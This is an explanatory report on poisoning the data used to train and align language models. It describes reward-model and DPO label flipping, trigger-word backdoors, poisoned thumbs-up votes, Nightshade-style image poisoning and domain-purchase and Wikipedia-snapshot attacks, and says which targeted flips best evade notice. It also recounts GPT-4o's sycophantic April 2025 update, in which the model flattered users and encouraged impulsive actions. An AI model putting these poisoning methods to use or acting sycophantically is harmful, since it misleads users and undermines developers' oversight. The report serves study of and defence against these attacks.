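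P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%. Suppose a customer of the energy company asks how to delay a payment. Answer A explains which form to fill in and by when, and answer B recommends looking at the website. If 90 of 100 annotators choose A, the lead that best fits their choices is

r_A − r_B = ln(90/10) ≈ 2.2

Paying 100 people to judge every pair would be far too expensive, so developers train a reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number for each answer. They adjust it to minimize −ln P(chosen over rejected) across a large set of different pairs. If annotators preferred the more specific reply in most pairs, the reward model learns to score specific replies higher, including replies no annotator has seen.

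The assistant then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty, whose strength is β, keeps the assistant close to the model it started as. If this training ran to its end, the odds of the assistant writing A rather than B would be

new odds = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

A lead of 2.2 multiplies the odds by 9 when β = 1 and by 81 when β = 0.5. A weak penalty therefore turns a moderate preference among annotators into a near certainty, even if that preference is false.

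### What reversed choices do to the scores

If somebody reverses a random share f of the 100 choices, the proportion in favour of A falls from 0.9 to 0.9 − 0.8f, and the lead shrinks:

| Choices reversed | Choices for A | Lead of A | Change in odds when β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | × 9 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | × 4.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | × 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | × 1.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | none |

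Answer A's lead halves when just under 19% of the choices are false, but A stays ahead until half of them are. A test that only checks which answer scores higher would show no change until then.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found much the same in real reward models. He trained an 86-million-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter model on a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, with some of the labels swapped at random. The better answer's average lead in score halved when 16% of the labels were false in the smaller model and when 33% were false in the larger one. With 10% false labels, the share of pairs that the reward model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which Wu thinks is unlikely to alarm anyone.

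Sabotage can reverse a preference more easily when annotators are closely split. If they prefer A to B by 60 to 40, reversing 11 choices puts B ahead, but if they prefer A by 90 to 10, it takes 41. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest leads, the signal was nearly destroyed, but reversing the 30% with the largest leads left it mostly intact. An annotator who wanted to avoid attention would also target close comparisons, because nobody could easily show that the choice was wrong.

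Wu then had a model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best. The picks got worse as the share of false labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. Yet the scores that each corrupted reward model gave its picks rose with the number of answers it could choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

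Large errors of this kind have gone unnoticed. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference data. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by reading the data months after its release.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model. It uses the assistant's own probabilities as the score:

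r(answer) = β × ln(probability in the model being trained / probability in the starting model)

An answer's score is positive if the assistant has become more likely to write it and negative if the assistant has become less likely to. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the assistant until the scores fit the annotators' choices. In the example with 90 votes to 10 and β = 1, the assistant's odds of writing A would again become nine times what they were.

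Suppose A leads by 2.2, so the formula gives A a 90% chance of winning. Another choice of A pushes the lead up with a force of 0.1, the part of the outcome the formula had not predicted. A choice of B pushes it down with a force of 0.9. Reversing one choice therefore changes the total push by 1, whatever the lead. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves this for a simplified version of DPO, in which the size of the effect depends on how different the two answers are and not on what the model has learned so far.

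### Whether that makes poisoning easier

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a malicious annotator who adds a trigger word to harmful requests and then rates the more harmful of two answers as better. They simulated this annotator by changing part of an Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons.

The reward model was easy to corrupt. When 212 of the comparisons (0.5%) were false, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the harmless answer higher in only 42.5% of pairs with the trigger present, down from 73%. Without the trigger, it was as accurate as before. The assistant was much harder to corrupt, and acquired the backdoor only when about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,100, were false. A rate of 3% was enough when Rando and Tramèr trained for twice as long or limited the attack to one topic. They suggest that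 5% may be impractical for a real attacker, even assuming that nobody checks the labels. One reason the assistant is harder to corrupt is that the annotator can't choose what it writes in the second stage, so the false reward has an effect only if the assistant happens to write something harmful.

Sanderson and colleagues found that even 5% false preferences had almost no effect unless they also poisoned the earlier fine-tuning data. Rando and Tramèr got different results, perhaps partly because they had left their poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, although they write that the attack works without this.

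DPO got its reputation as the weaker method from *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). The paper used the same Anthropic data and reported that poisoning 0.5% of it, or 212 comparisons, was enough to make a model harmful when the trigger appeared. The researchers selected the most influential comparisons using a model they had first trained on the clean data. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, the selected 0.5% led to an average of 3.42, while a random 0.5% led to 2.26, no higher than a random 0.1% did. It took a random 4% to match the selected comparisons.

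Annotators can't choose which comparisons they are given, so the figure for randomly selected comparisons is the relevant one. It is close to what Rando and Tramèr needed with a reward model. Practising on another model wouldn't have helped much either, because the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 almost never overlapped with those for the other two models tested. *SAFER* (2025) cites an even lower figure of 0.3% from other work, but that attacker also had to calculate which labels to select.

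Without a trigger, an attacker has to corrupt far more of the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse 25% of it, again carefully selected, to do as much harm as reversing a random 50%. A worker who wants the assistant to be bad for everyone would need this kind of attack.

Theory gives some reason to think DPO is more resistant to poisoning. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many false pairs an attacker must add to force a chosen behaviour on a simplified model. The further this behaviour is from the starting model, the more DPO tends to stay near the start, compared with training through a reward model. Yang and colleagues summarise another result from the paper, that the number of false pairs must grow in proportion to the honest data. The attacker in Nika and colleagues' paper has to change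 behaviour that the honest pairs also affect, unlike someone planting a backdoor in pre-training.

Attackers who can only reverse existing comparisons have even less freedom, and Yang and colleagues show that they may be unable to produce some behaviours. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) works out the smallest number of reversals needed to produce the behaviours that are possible. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that tolerates a limited number of reversals.

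### The same dose in different models

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 22 models in the same way through DPO. They changed 3% of the preference pairs so that the preferred answer mentioned a particular company or political subject whenever a short question followed the user's request. On average, adding the question made such mentions 0.7 percentage points more frequent in the least affected model and 82 points more frequent in the most affected. Model size didn't explain the difference. In the Qwen-2.5 family, a model with 14 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 7 billion (78 points against 31), while in the Llama-2 family the smaller model was more vulnerable (67 points against 12).

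*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test in which poisoned training pairs, making up 10% of the data, favoured answers with a negative view of AI, a bias that a worried employee might want to introduce. On new prompts, the attack succeeded 30% of the time with the model Pythia and 7% with Qwen. Both models had learned to rank the hostile answer higher in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to their own answers.

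In both experiments, the attackers wrote or rewrote the preferred answers, which an annotator who only compares answers can't do.

### Votes from ordinary users

Chatbot users can often click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Each vote applies to a single answer, so the developer needs a training method that doesn't require pairs of answers. One such method, KTO, makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point.

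Users can only vote on what the model writes, which seems to give them less power than annotators. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, got around this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and giving a thumbs-up to the false one when it appeared. They invented an animal called a wag and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them poisoned. The model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the poisoned prompts had also contained the question.

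When Hillel and colleagues simply asked the model what a wag was, it went back to its old answer. Even with 5,000 poisoned votes among 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. The attack using false financial news also failed on open questions at the ordinary doses. But after 200 poisoned votes for insecure code, 60% of the model's open-ended solutions left out a security check on the connection. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen something the model already does than to replace what it knows.

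The honest votes did little to dilute the false ones. In multiple-choice questions about financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before any poisoning and 73% of the time after 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 honest ones. When the researchers repeated the wag experiment with DPO, they reported only 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions, yet they call these results comparable.

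Hillel and colleagues built the feedback log themselves and did not attack a live product. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. A provider that trains on votes might, for example, limit how many it takes from one account, or notice 200 requests for a random choice on the same subject. Still, the experiment suggests that votes can affect more than a chatbot's tone.

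Honest feedback can also be bad training data. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a chatbot, presumably sincerely, for an answer that broke its safety rules.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several weighted reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

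An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen without a single false vote. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the votes put the flattering one 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins:

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4

If the main signal has 60%, it loses:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2

OpenAI's checks before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. Two days after the release, the sycophancy was obvious. OpenAI changed the system prompt that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused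 too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, goes further in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* and calls it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

This case is better evidence than any of the experiments that votes can change a widely used model, but it is weak evidence that a saboteur could do it, because a very large number of people were voting the same way and OpenAI had chosen to give their votes more influence. OpenAI also can't say how much of the change came from the votes, since it altered several things at once.

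### Employees who correct their possible replacement

Suppose the energy company asks its support staff to rate and correct an assistant that may take over their work. Whether their feedback trains anything depends on the product, the contract and the company's own plans. OpenAI's account concerns the consumer version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't settle what happens to ratings in an assistant that an employer has bought. A thumbs-down could go into a training set, a report for the project manager, or a log that nobody opens, and the person clicking it usually can't tell which.

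The report for the manager may be a worker's most direct way to influence the decision. Suppose twelve people test the assistant and would honestly approve 80% of its answers. If three of them reject everything instead, the approval rate falls to 60%, which could end the project even though the model hasn't changed. But this sabotage is easy to spot, because three approval rates of zero stand out when the other testers are at 80%, and anyone can reread the rejected answers.

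If the company does train on the feedback, one person has little influence on general quality. In a team of 40 who supply equal amounts, a worker who reverses all of their own choices falsifies 2.5% of the total. In the example with 90 votes to 10, this reduces A's lead from 2.20 to 1.99. The developer may also combine the staff's choices with other signals, which reduces their weight further. The exception is again a rare subject that only one agent handles.

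Corrections give an employee more power than votes do because the employee writes the preferred answer, as the attackers did in *PoisonBench*. A correction can include a false deadline that the assistant would never have suggested. But the log then contains the assistant's draft, the employee's version and probably the employee's name. If the correction was part of a real conversation, the customer has also received the false deadline and may complain. A reviewer who knows the hardship rules would see the mistake at once.

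Reversed choices leave much less to find. Honest people disagree so often about which answer is better that, in the Anthropic data, researchers and annotators agreed on only 63% of comparisons. Someone with that rate who starts to reverse every tenth choice would still agree with the researchers 60.4% of the time:

0.9 × 63% + 0.1 × 37% = 60.4%

Over 1,000 comparisons, chance typically moves an honest person's rate by about 1.5 points, so a drop of 2.6 points does not prove sabotage. Reversing every choice would lower the rate to 37%, which any reviewer should notice. Gold questions help only where one answer is clearly better, so they don't catch reversals on close calls, which do the most damage.

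Asking the employee to explain a suspicious choice may not help either. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers and then justify their choices, but in 200 cases he showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They didn't notice the swap 91% of the time, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made. So an honest employee may defend a rating they entered by mistake, and a good explanation doesn't show that the rating was sincere.

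People can also misreport their preferences to try to improve the assistant. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the usual ways of combining ratings can reward labellers for misreporting. A support agent who thinks the assistant is far too strict with poor customers might reject every strict answer, including the correct ones, to make it more lenient, and those rejections could look very much like sabotage in the log.

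None of these studies documents an employee who spoiled feedback to stop an assistant from taking their job. The experimenters wrote or altered the false data themselves, and nobody sabotaged ChatGPT in April 2025. The closest case is the anonymous contractor who spoke to Cox, but that person was comparing answers for AI companies rather than correcting a tool at their own workplace.

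## Poisoning public data: artists, programmers and organised campaigns

When an employee spoils a correction, the company's log records who did it. People who don't work for AI companies can try to poison their training data by posting pictures, code or articles on the open web, because the companies collect public pages in bulk. Illustrators, programmers and people from the AI industry have all tried this, for different reasons.

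### From web page to training set

Developers of language models start with a crawler, a program that downloads a page, follows its links to other pages, and repeats the process across much of the web. The downloaded text includes menus, advertisements, spam and huge numbers of copies, so the developers clean it. Filters discard pages that look worthless, for example because they keep repeating one line. Deduplication removes pages or passages that occur many times.

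Neither step checks whether a page is true, so a well-written falsehood can pass through both. Crude attacks are less likely to get through, because a thousand identical copies of a false page may be reduced to one, and a filter might well discard gibberish like that in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Many developers also use datasets that other people have compiled. Most earlier research on poisoning had not addressed whether an outsider could get false examples into these datasets, but *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do it.

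The first concerns datasets of captioned pictures, which are often just lists of web addresses and captions because the pictures take up too much space and belong to other people. Each user downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys them controls what users download from them. At the prices of the time, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures.

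Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains, returned an error message instead of a picture, and counted the visitors. In six months they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. They also trained their own image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. They left the captions unchanged because buying a domain gives no control over them. The model put a chosen picture in the wrong category 60% of the time.

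The other way is to edit Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, and a false edit stays in a snapshot permanently if it is online when the snapshot program reaches the article. The program worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could have known roughly when to make the edit.

Carlini and colleagues were warning about what could happen. They searched two datasets for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison them and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The researchers warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six of whom adopted a check that compares each downloaded picture with a fingerprint of the original. They recommended that Wikipedia take its snapshots in random order, or hold edits back long enough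 for moderators to reverse the bad ones.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Crawlers already find illustrators' pictures, so illustrators can poison training data without using expired domains. Website owners can post a file to ask crawlers to stay away, but Carlini and colleagues note that the programs people use to download datasets ignore it. Some illustrators have therefore started altering their pictures.

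*Glaze* (2023) describes the danger it is meant to guard against. Someone collects an artist's work, fine-tunes a freely available image generator on it, and can then make new pictures in that artist's style. A client who likes the style may no longer need to hire the artist, so this case comes closer than the others here to workers fearing for their livelihoods.

An image generator represents a picture as a list of numbers that describe what it shows and how the artist painted it. The Glaze program makes small changes to the pixels that people hardly notice but that shift the numbers describing the style. A generator trained on the altered pictures learns the wrong style, so its imitations look recognizably different from the artist's own work. Glaze isn't meant to harm anything else the generator can do.

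Nightshade, a later tool from the team behind Glaze, alters pictures to poison the training data of image generators. *GLEAN* (2024), a paper on removing such alterations, explains that a Nightshade picture still matches its caption for a human viewer, but the model's numerical representation of it is far from what the caption describes. A picture of a dog with the caption "dog" might look to the model like a cat. If enough of these pictures get into the training data, the generator learns the wrong meaning of "dog" and gives bad results to everyone who asks for one.

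*Nightshade* (2023) presents poisoning as a deterrent, arguing that AI companies would respect requests not to use a picture if ignoring them could damage a model. Disney, for instance, could apply Nightshade to its pictures of Cinderella. This depends on the attack needing only a small number of pictures, so that it works even if crawlers collect a fraction of what artists post. The paper adds that if companies learn to detect the altered pictures and discard them, the pictures stay out of the training data, as their owners wanted.

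This answer fails if a company can clean the pictures. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a program that does so. Because anyone can download the protection tools, they could produce as many altered pictures as they needed and train a model to recognize what the tools leave behind. Their model estimates the alteration in a picture and subtracts it:

clean picture = altered picture − estimated alteration

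LightShed identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no untreated ones. A company could use it to clean most of the pictures it detected and then train on them. Foerster and colleagues also tested LightShed on Glaze and found that a single model could recognize pictures treated with several different protection tools.

Before LightShed, other methods had already removed much of Glaze's effect. Glaze's makers responded by releasing version 2.1, which they said was more resistant, and pointed out that those methods also made the pictures worse. *GLEAN* then trained its own remover on version 2.1 and describes the results as promising. Artists are at a disadvantage because crawlers' copies of a picture posted in 2023 keep that year's protection, while a company can clean them with whatever tool exists on the day it trains.

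According to the University of Cambridge (2025), the researchers published their work partly to let artists know how weak the protection is. Many will have relied on it, since LightShed's website puts the combined downloads of Glaze and Nightshade at more than 8.8 million. Download counts don't show how many altered pictures reached a training set, though. There seems to be no public demonstration that either tool has damaged a commercial image generator, or that any company cleans pictures with LightShed.

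### Deleted answers on Stack Overflow

In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free, announced an agreement with OpenAI. According to Bilic Arar's *Do not delete*, OpenAI would get access to years of answers to improve its models, and ChatGPT would credit the community.

Some Stack Overflow users began to remove or alter their answers. HITB's *Stack Overflow users sabotage their posts after OpenAI deal* quotes one user's post: "I'm just going to delete/deface my answers one by one." Tom's Hardware's *Stack Overflow bans users en masse for rebelling against OpenAI partnership* describes a user called Ben who edited his most successful answers. Stack Overflow restored the posts and suspended the protesters. It banned one account for seven days, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024). The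 moderators argued that the answers were part of a collective work, so users could delete them only in exceptional cases.

ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers* reports anger that OpenAI would train on people's contributions without their permission. Programmers also had reason to wonder how such a model would affect their profession, but that concern didn't set off the protest.

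Deleting an answer is a data strike, but defacing one is harder to classify. A protest message gives a model nothing useful to learn from, but only a wrong answer that looks right would poison the model. Such an answer would also mislead any programmer who came to the page for help.

No effect on an OpenAI model is known, and one is unlikely. Stack Overflow reversed the edits it noticed, and it could give OpenAI earlier versions of answers even if the edits stayed on the public page. The answers had also been public for years, so crawlers had plenty of time to copy them before the edits.

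### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, the campaign that cites Souly and colleagues, began in January 2026. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), it asks website owners to link to pages of false or harmful material so that AI crawlers will follow the links and collect it. The organisers are said to work in the AI industry. The evidence for this is an anonymous source who told The Register about the project. According to the extract in Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the source works for a major American technology company involved in the AI boom.

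If that is true, some people who want AI models to fail work in the industry that builds them. They open their statement of purpose by agreeing with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns that AI endangers humanity. They aren't trying to save their jobs, which they would presumably put at risk if they succeeded.

Outsiders have read the campaign differently. In a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one person took it for a form of copyright protection that gives real data to companies that pay and poisoned data to those that steal. Another replied that the site read more like a plain declaration that AI is a threat. A third welcomed the idea of smarter crawlers, because the current ones keep downloading the same unchanged pages and website owners pay for the traffic.

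The study that inspired the campaign gives it less support than its organisers seem to think. The 250 documents planted a backdoor, while Poison Fountain wants to make models worse in general, which depends on the poisoning rate. Souly and colleagues' largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and their 250 poisoned documents contained about 1,700 tokens each. Poisoning 1% of that training text would have taken some 1.5 million documents of the same length:

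0.01 × 260,000,000,000 / 1,700 ≈ 1,500,000

Commercial models train on much more text than that. All the documents would also have to survive filtering and deduplication, and a company that recognizes one source of poisoned pages can exclude everything from it.

Nobody has shown that the campaign has made a commercial model worse. As a Hacker News commenter predicted, it may still cost AI companies money by forcing them to check their data more carefully.

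### The hot-dog champion

However, a single false page can quickly get into chatbots' answers. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a 2026 championship in South Dakota that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots, including Google's Gemini app, were repeating his claims.

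Retrieval is a far more likely explanation than training data, which the title of the blog post blames. Developers take weeks or months to train and release a new model, so a page written yesterday is very unlikely to have changed the parameters of today's chatbot. But a chatbot that searches the web can find the page as soon as a search engine has indexed it. Asking the same question with web search switched off would test this explanation.

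The journalist also chose a question that no accurate page answered, so his article was the best match available, like the only page on hardship exceptions in the energy company's document store. A false claim about the capital of France would have had to compete with millions of correct pages.

Crawlers may later collect the article for training as well. By then they will also find reports in which the journalist explains the joke, so a future model could describe the hoax instead of repeating it as fact.

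Poisoning public data offers little to a worker who wants to discredit an AI assistant at the office. An assistant that searches only the company's own documents won't retrieve a poisoned web page, and if it does search the web, the company can block the site.

### Bargaining with data

The people in these cases mostly acted alone, even when thousands of others were doing something similar. Vincent and colleagues observe that technology companies depend on the public as a group. They define *data leverage* as the power people have because technology depends on data they produce. A group exerts it by taking action that harms a company's technology or helps a competitor's, or by threatening to. They describe three kinds of action, which they call data levers: data strikes, data poisoning and *conscious data contribution*, which means giving data to an organisation one would rather support.

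The number of participants matters because each extra piece of data adds less value than the last. Ten thousand more film ratings would barely improve a system that has already learned from a million, and losing ten thousand would do it little harm. A strike by a random 1% of users would probably go unnoticed. Vincent and colleagues suggest two ways for a small group to have more effect. It can concentrate on one subject, for instance by deleting only ratings of horror films, which would spoil the recommendations for that genre without affecting others. Or it can recruit the most active users, who supply much more data than the average user.

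Deleting old data hurts a company only if it retrains its models without that data. There is some precedent for forcing a company to do that. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, made a company delete customers' photographs and the face-recognition models it had trained on them.

Leverage also needs a demand. A union is using data leverage if it tells an employer that its members will stop correcting the assistant until they have a guarantee against layoffs. An employee who secretly falsifies corrections isn't, because the employer doesn't know there is anyone to negotiate with. Nightshade was designed to give picture owners leverage, since a company can avoid the damage by respecting their wishes. Poison Fountain offers companies no such bargain, at least if its purpose is to fight AI as a threat.

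### What one per cent can do

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large a group has to be to influence a model through the data its members supply. Their main theorem concerns a classifier, a model that sorts things into categories. Suppose a freelancing website uses one to tag résumés with skills, and a group of members wants a particular tag. They all add the same signal to their résumés, such as an unusual character that no client will notice, and label each résumé with that tag. The website then trains the classifier on everybody's résumés.

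The theorem needs four quantities:

- α is the group's share of all the résumés.
- ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal.
- y* is the tag the group wants.
- S is the share of résumés that the trained classifier would tag with y* if somebody added the signal to them.

In the simple form that *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives, for a classifier that makes the best possible use of its data, the theorem is

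S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

Take a website with 100,000 résumés and a group of 1%, so α = 0.01. The signal occurs in one of every 1,000 ordinary résumés, so ξ = 0.001. Then

S ≥ 1 − (0.99 / 0.01) × 0.001 = 1 − 0.099 = 90.1%

The group can be sure that the signal will work on at least 90.1% of résumés.

This follows from a vote count like the one for false conversations. The group has 1,000 résumés with the signal, and 99 ordinary résumés also have it. For each version of a résumé with the signal, the classifier gives the group's tag if the group's résumés outnumber the ordinary ones. In the worst case, each of the 99 cancels one of the group's, and the group still wins on 901 of its 1,000.

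Everything therefore depends on how rare the signal is. If it occurs in one ordinary résumé in 10,000, the guarantee rises to 99%. If it occurs in one in 100, the guarantee drops to 1%, and with anything much more common the theorem promises nothing. Hardt and colleagues also turn the formula round to get what they call the *critical mass*, the smallest group that can reach a given level of success. In the same simple form, it is at most

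α = ξ / (1 − S + ξ)

If a signal appears in one in 1,000 résumés, a group making up just under 1% of the total is enough for 90% success. If the signal is ten times rarer, the group can be about a tenth of that size.

Real classifiers fall short of the ideal, which weakens the guarantee. Hardt and colleagues published a revision in 2024 that corrects the amount by which it weakens. The theorem also assumes that the members are a random sample of the population, but people who join a campaign usually have something in common.

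This kind of planting is technically a backdoor, but its purpose isn't sabotage. Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial", because the members want better results from a system they continue to use. The theorem doesn't help a group that wants the system to perform badly at everything, because the unaltered examples would outweigh the group's.

### Thirty thousand résumés

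Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 real résumés from a large website for freelancers. They trained a small language model to tag each résumé with up to ten skills in software and IT, using 25,000 résumés for training and the rest for testing. They repeated the training more than 2,000 times, varying the size of the group that planted a small dash, taken from an unused set of formatting symbols, after every 20 words in its résumés.

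When the group could change both the text and the tags, it controlled the model's answers by altering fewer than 125 résumés, well under 0.5% of the training data. As the theory predicts, the spacing of the dashes made little difference, because a symbol that nobody else uses is just as rare however often the group repeats it. Training the model for longer made small groups more effective, which the theory also predicts, since a model that learns more from its data also learns more from the group's part of it.

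But freelancers don't always choose the tags that a website trains on, so Hardt and colleagues also tested a group that changed only the text of résumés that already had the desired tag. This took about 10% of the résumés with that tag. For database administrators, that was about 1% of all the résumés, and for software developers about 5%, or some 1,250 people. The model then added the tag to other résumés with the signal, but didn't reliably make it the first choice. The tag became the first choice more often when the researchers gave some résumés random tags, because honest evidence then competed less with the group's signal.

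The experiment used a real model and real data, but a program simulated the group by altering files. A campaign on a real website would have to persuade those 1,250 people to take part, keep the plan secret and remember to insert the dash.

### Why anyone would join

Hardt and colleagues include a short calculation about persuasion, based on the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. Joining costs each member c, in time, fees or risk. A member gets a benefit equal to the group's success, S. Someone who stays out gets a fraction γ of that benefit anyway. A person who thinks only of their own interest joins if

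S − c > γS, which is the same as S > c / (1 − γ)

If joining costs 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people have a reason to join once the group's success (S) reaches 0.4, and the group can then grow by itself. If outsiders get 90% of the benefit, S would have to reach 2, which is impossible because it can't exceed 1.

Freelancers who plant a signal can keep most of the benefit by not sharing the signal with others. *Performative Prediction* adds that a member's earnings depend on how much the classifier's decision is worth. If the website promotes everyone with the tag and promotion brings in $100 a month, a success rate of 90.1% is worth at least $90.10 a month on average.

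Workers who sabotage an AI system to save their jobs are in a much worse position. If the assistant fails and the company drops it, everybody in the department keeps their job, including those who never touched the data. Outsiders get the whole benefit (γ = 1), so no level of success makes the risk worthwhile for a selfish person. People sometimes act out of anger or solidarity, and unions exist partly because they can overcome this problem. But the formula suggests one reason organised sabotage of this kind might be rare.

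### Groups that get in each other's way

Several groups may act on the same system without knowing of each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé task with two groups, each with its own goal. Their success rates could fall from almost 100% when each group acted alone to nearly 25% when both acted at the same time.

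The simple theorem doesn't predict this for groups with different signals, because it treats every version of a résumé separately, whereas in a real network one group's examples can shift the parameters that another group relies on. In a second experiment, on film recommendations, Karan and colleagues studied groups whose members gave certain films the highest or lowest possible rating, and found that a group's size mattered more than how similar its members were.

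*Sync or Sink* (2025) extended the theory to noisy data and two groups, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extended it to any number of groups. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) also accounted for the limited data that a real group has. Its formula compares the weight a group puts behind its signal with the weight of everyone who links the same signal to another label.

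Suppose two groups of 1,000 people on the website with 100,000 résumés happen to choose the same signal. If they want the same tag, they act as one group of 2%, and the guarantee rises from 90.1% to 95.1%. If not, they cancel each other out and neither has any guarantee, so a handful of ordinary résumés could decide the outcome. With 1,500 people against 500, the larger group still has a lead of 1,000 and will mostly get the tag it wants, while the smaller group's effort is wasted.

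Battiloro and colleagues also work out what a group can guarantee its members when it knows little about the others. A group that knows nothing has to assume the worst, so its guarantee can be very low even though the campaign might succeed. It can guarantee more if it has some overall figures on what the others are doing. Talking to them would be better still, but each additional person who knows the signal might tell the company.

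Illustrators who poison their pictures face a mild coordination problem. *Nightshade* suggests that Disney agree with other companies on what a poisoned picture of a mermaid should resemble. If each company chose something different, the false examples would train the model towards different wrong images.

### When the company reacts

The original theory assumes that the company trains on whatever it receives. Stack Overflow didn't, and its moderators undid the protest using only the edit history. Once somebody noticed the dash in the résumé experiment, the website could just as easily delete it from every résumé before training. The group would then have to find a new signal and tell all its members.

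A company can also train its models in a way that weakens groups without looking for them. One method is *differential privacy*, which developers use to keep a model from revealing what is in any one person's data. The training program caps how much a single example can change the parameters in each step and adds random noise. In the simplest definition, including or removing one person's data can change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. The developer chooses ε, and a smaller value means more privacy.

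The limit also weakens the influence of a group. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collectives under this kind of training and, according to Battiloro and colleagues, finds that the method can impede them. But the formal protection fades quickly as a group grows, because the limit for k people is e^(kε). With ε = 0.01, a very strict setting, one person can change a probability by up to about 1%, and 100 people by a factor of up to 2.7. For 1,000 people the limit is a factor of about 22,000, which is too loose to rule out any effect that matters. The noise can still drown out their signal in practice, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

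The cap and the noise also affect honest examples, especially those about rare subjects, where the model has few others to learn from. This may not matter to an online store, but it would make the energy company's assistant less reliable on hardship cases and medical equipment, the questions on which its honest support staff had the most to teach it.

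## Protecting datasets and trained models

Differential privacy limits the effect of false examples only after they reach the training program. Stopping them earlier is cheaper, and a company can start as soon as someone writes or changes a document.

### Who wrote it and who changed it

NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025) gives voluntary advice on protecting the data behind AI systems. Security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain issued it jointly in May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement by the American government's cybersecurity agency, encourages operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy companies, to review the advice.

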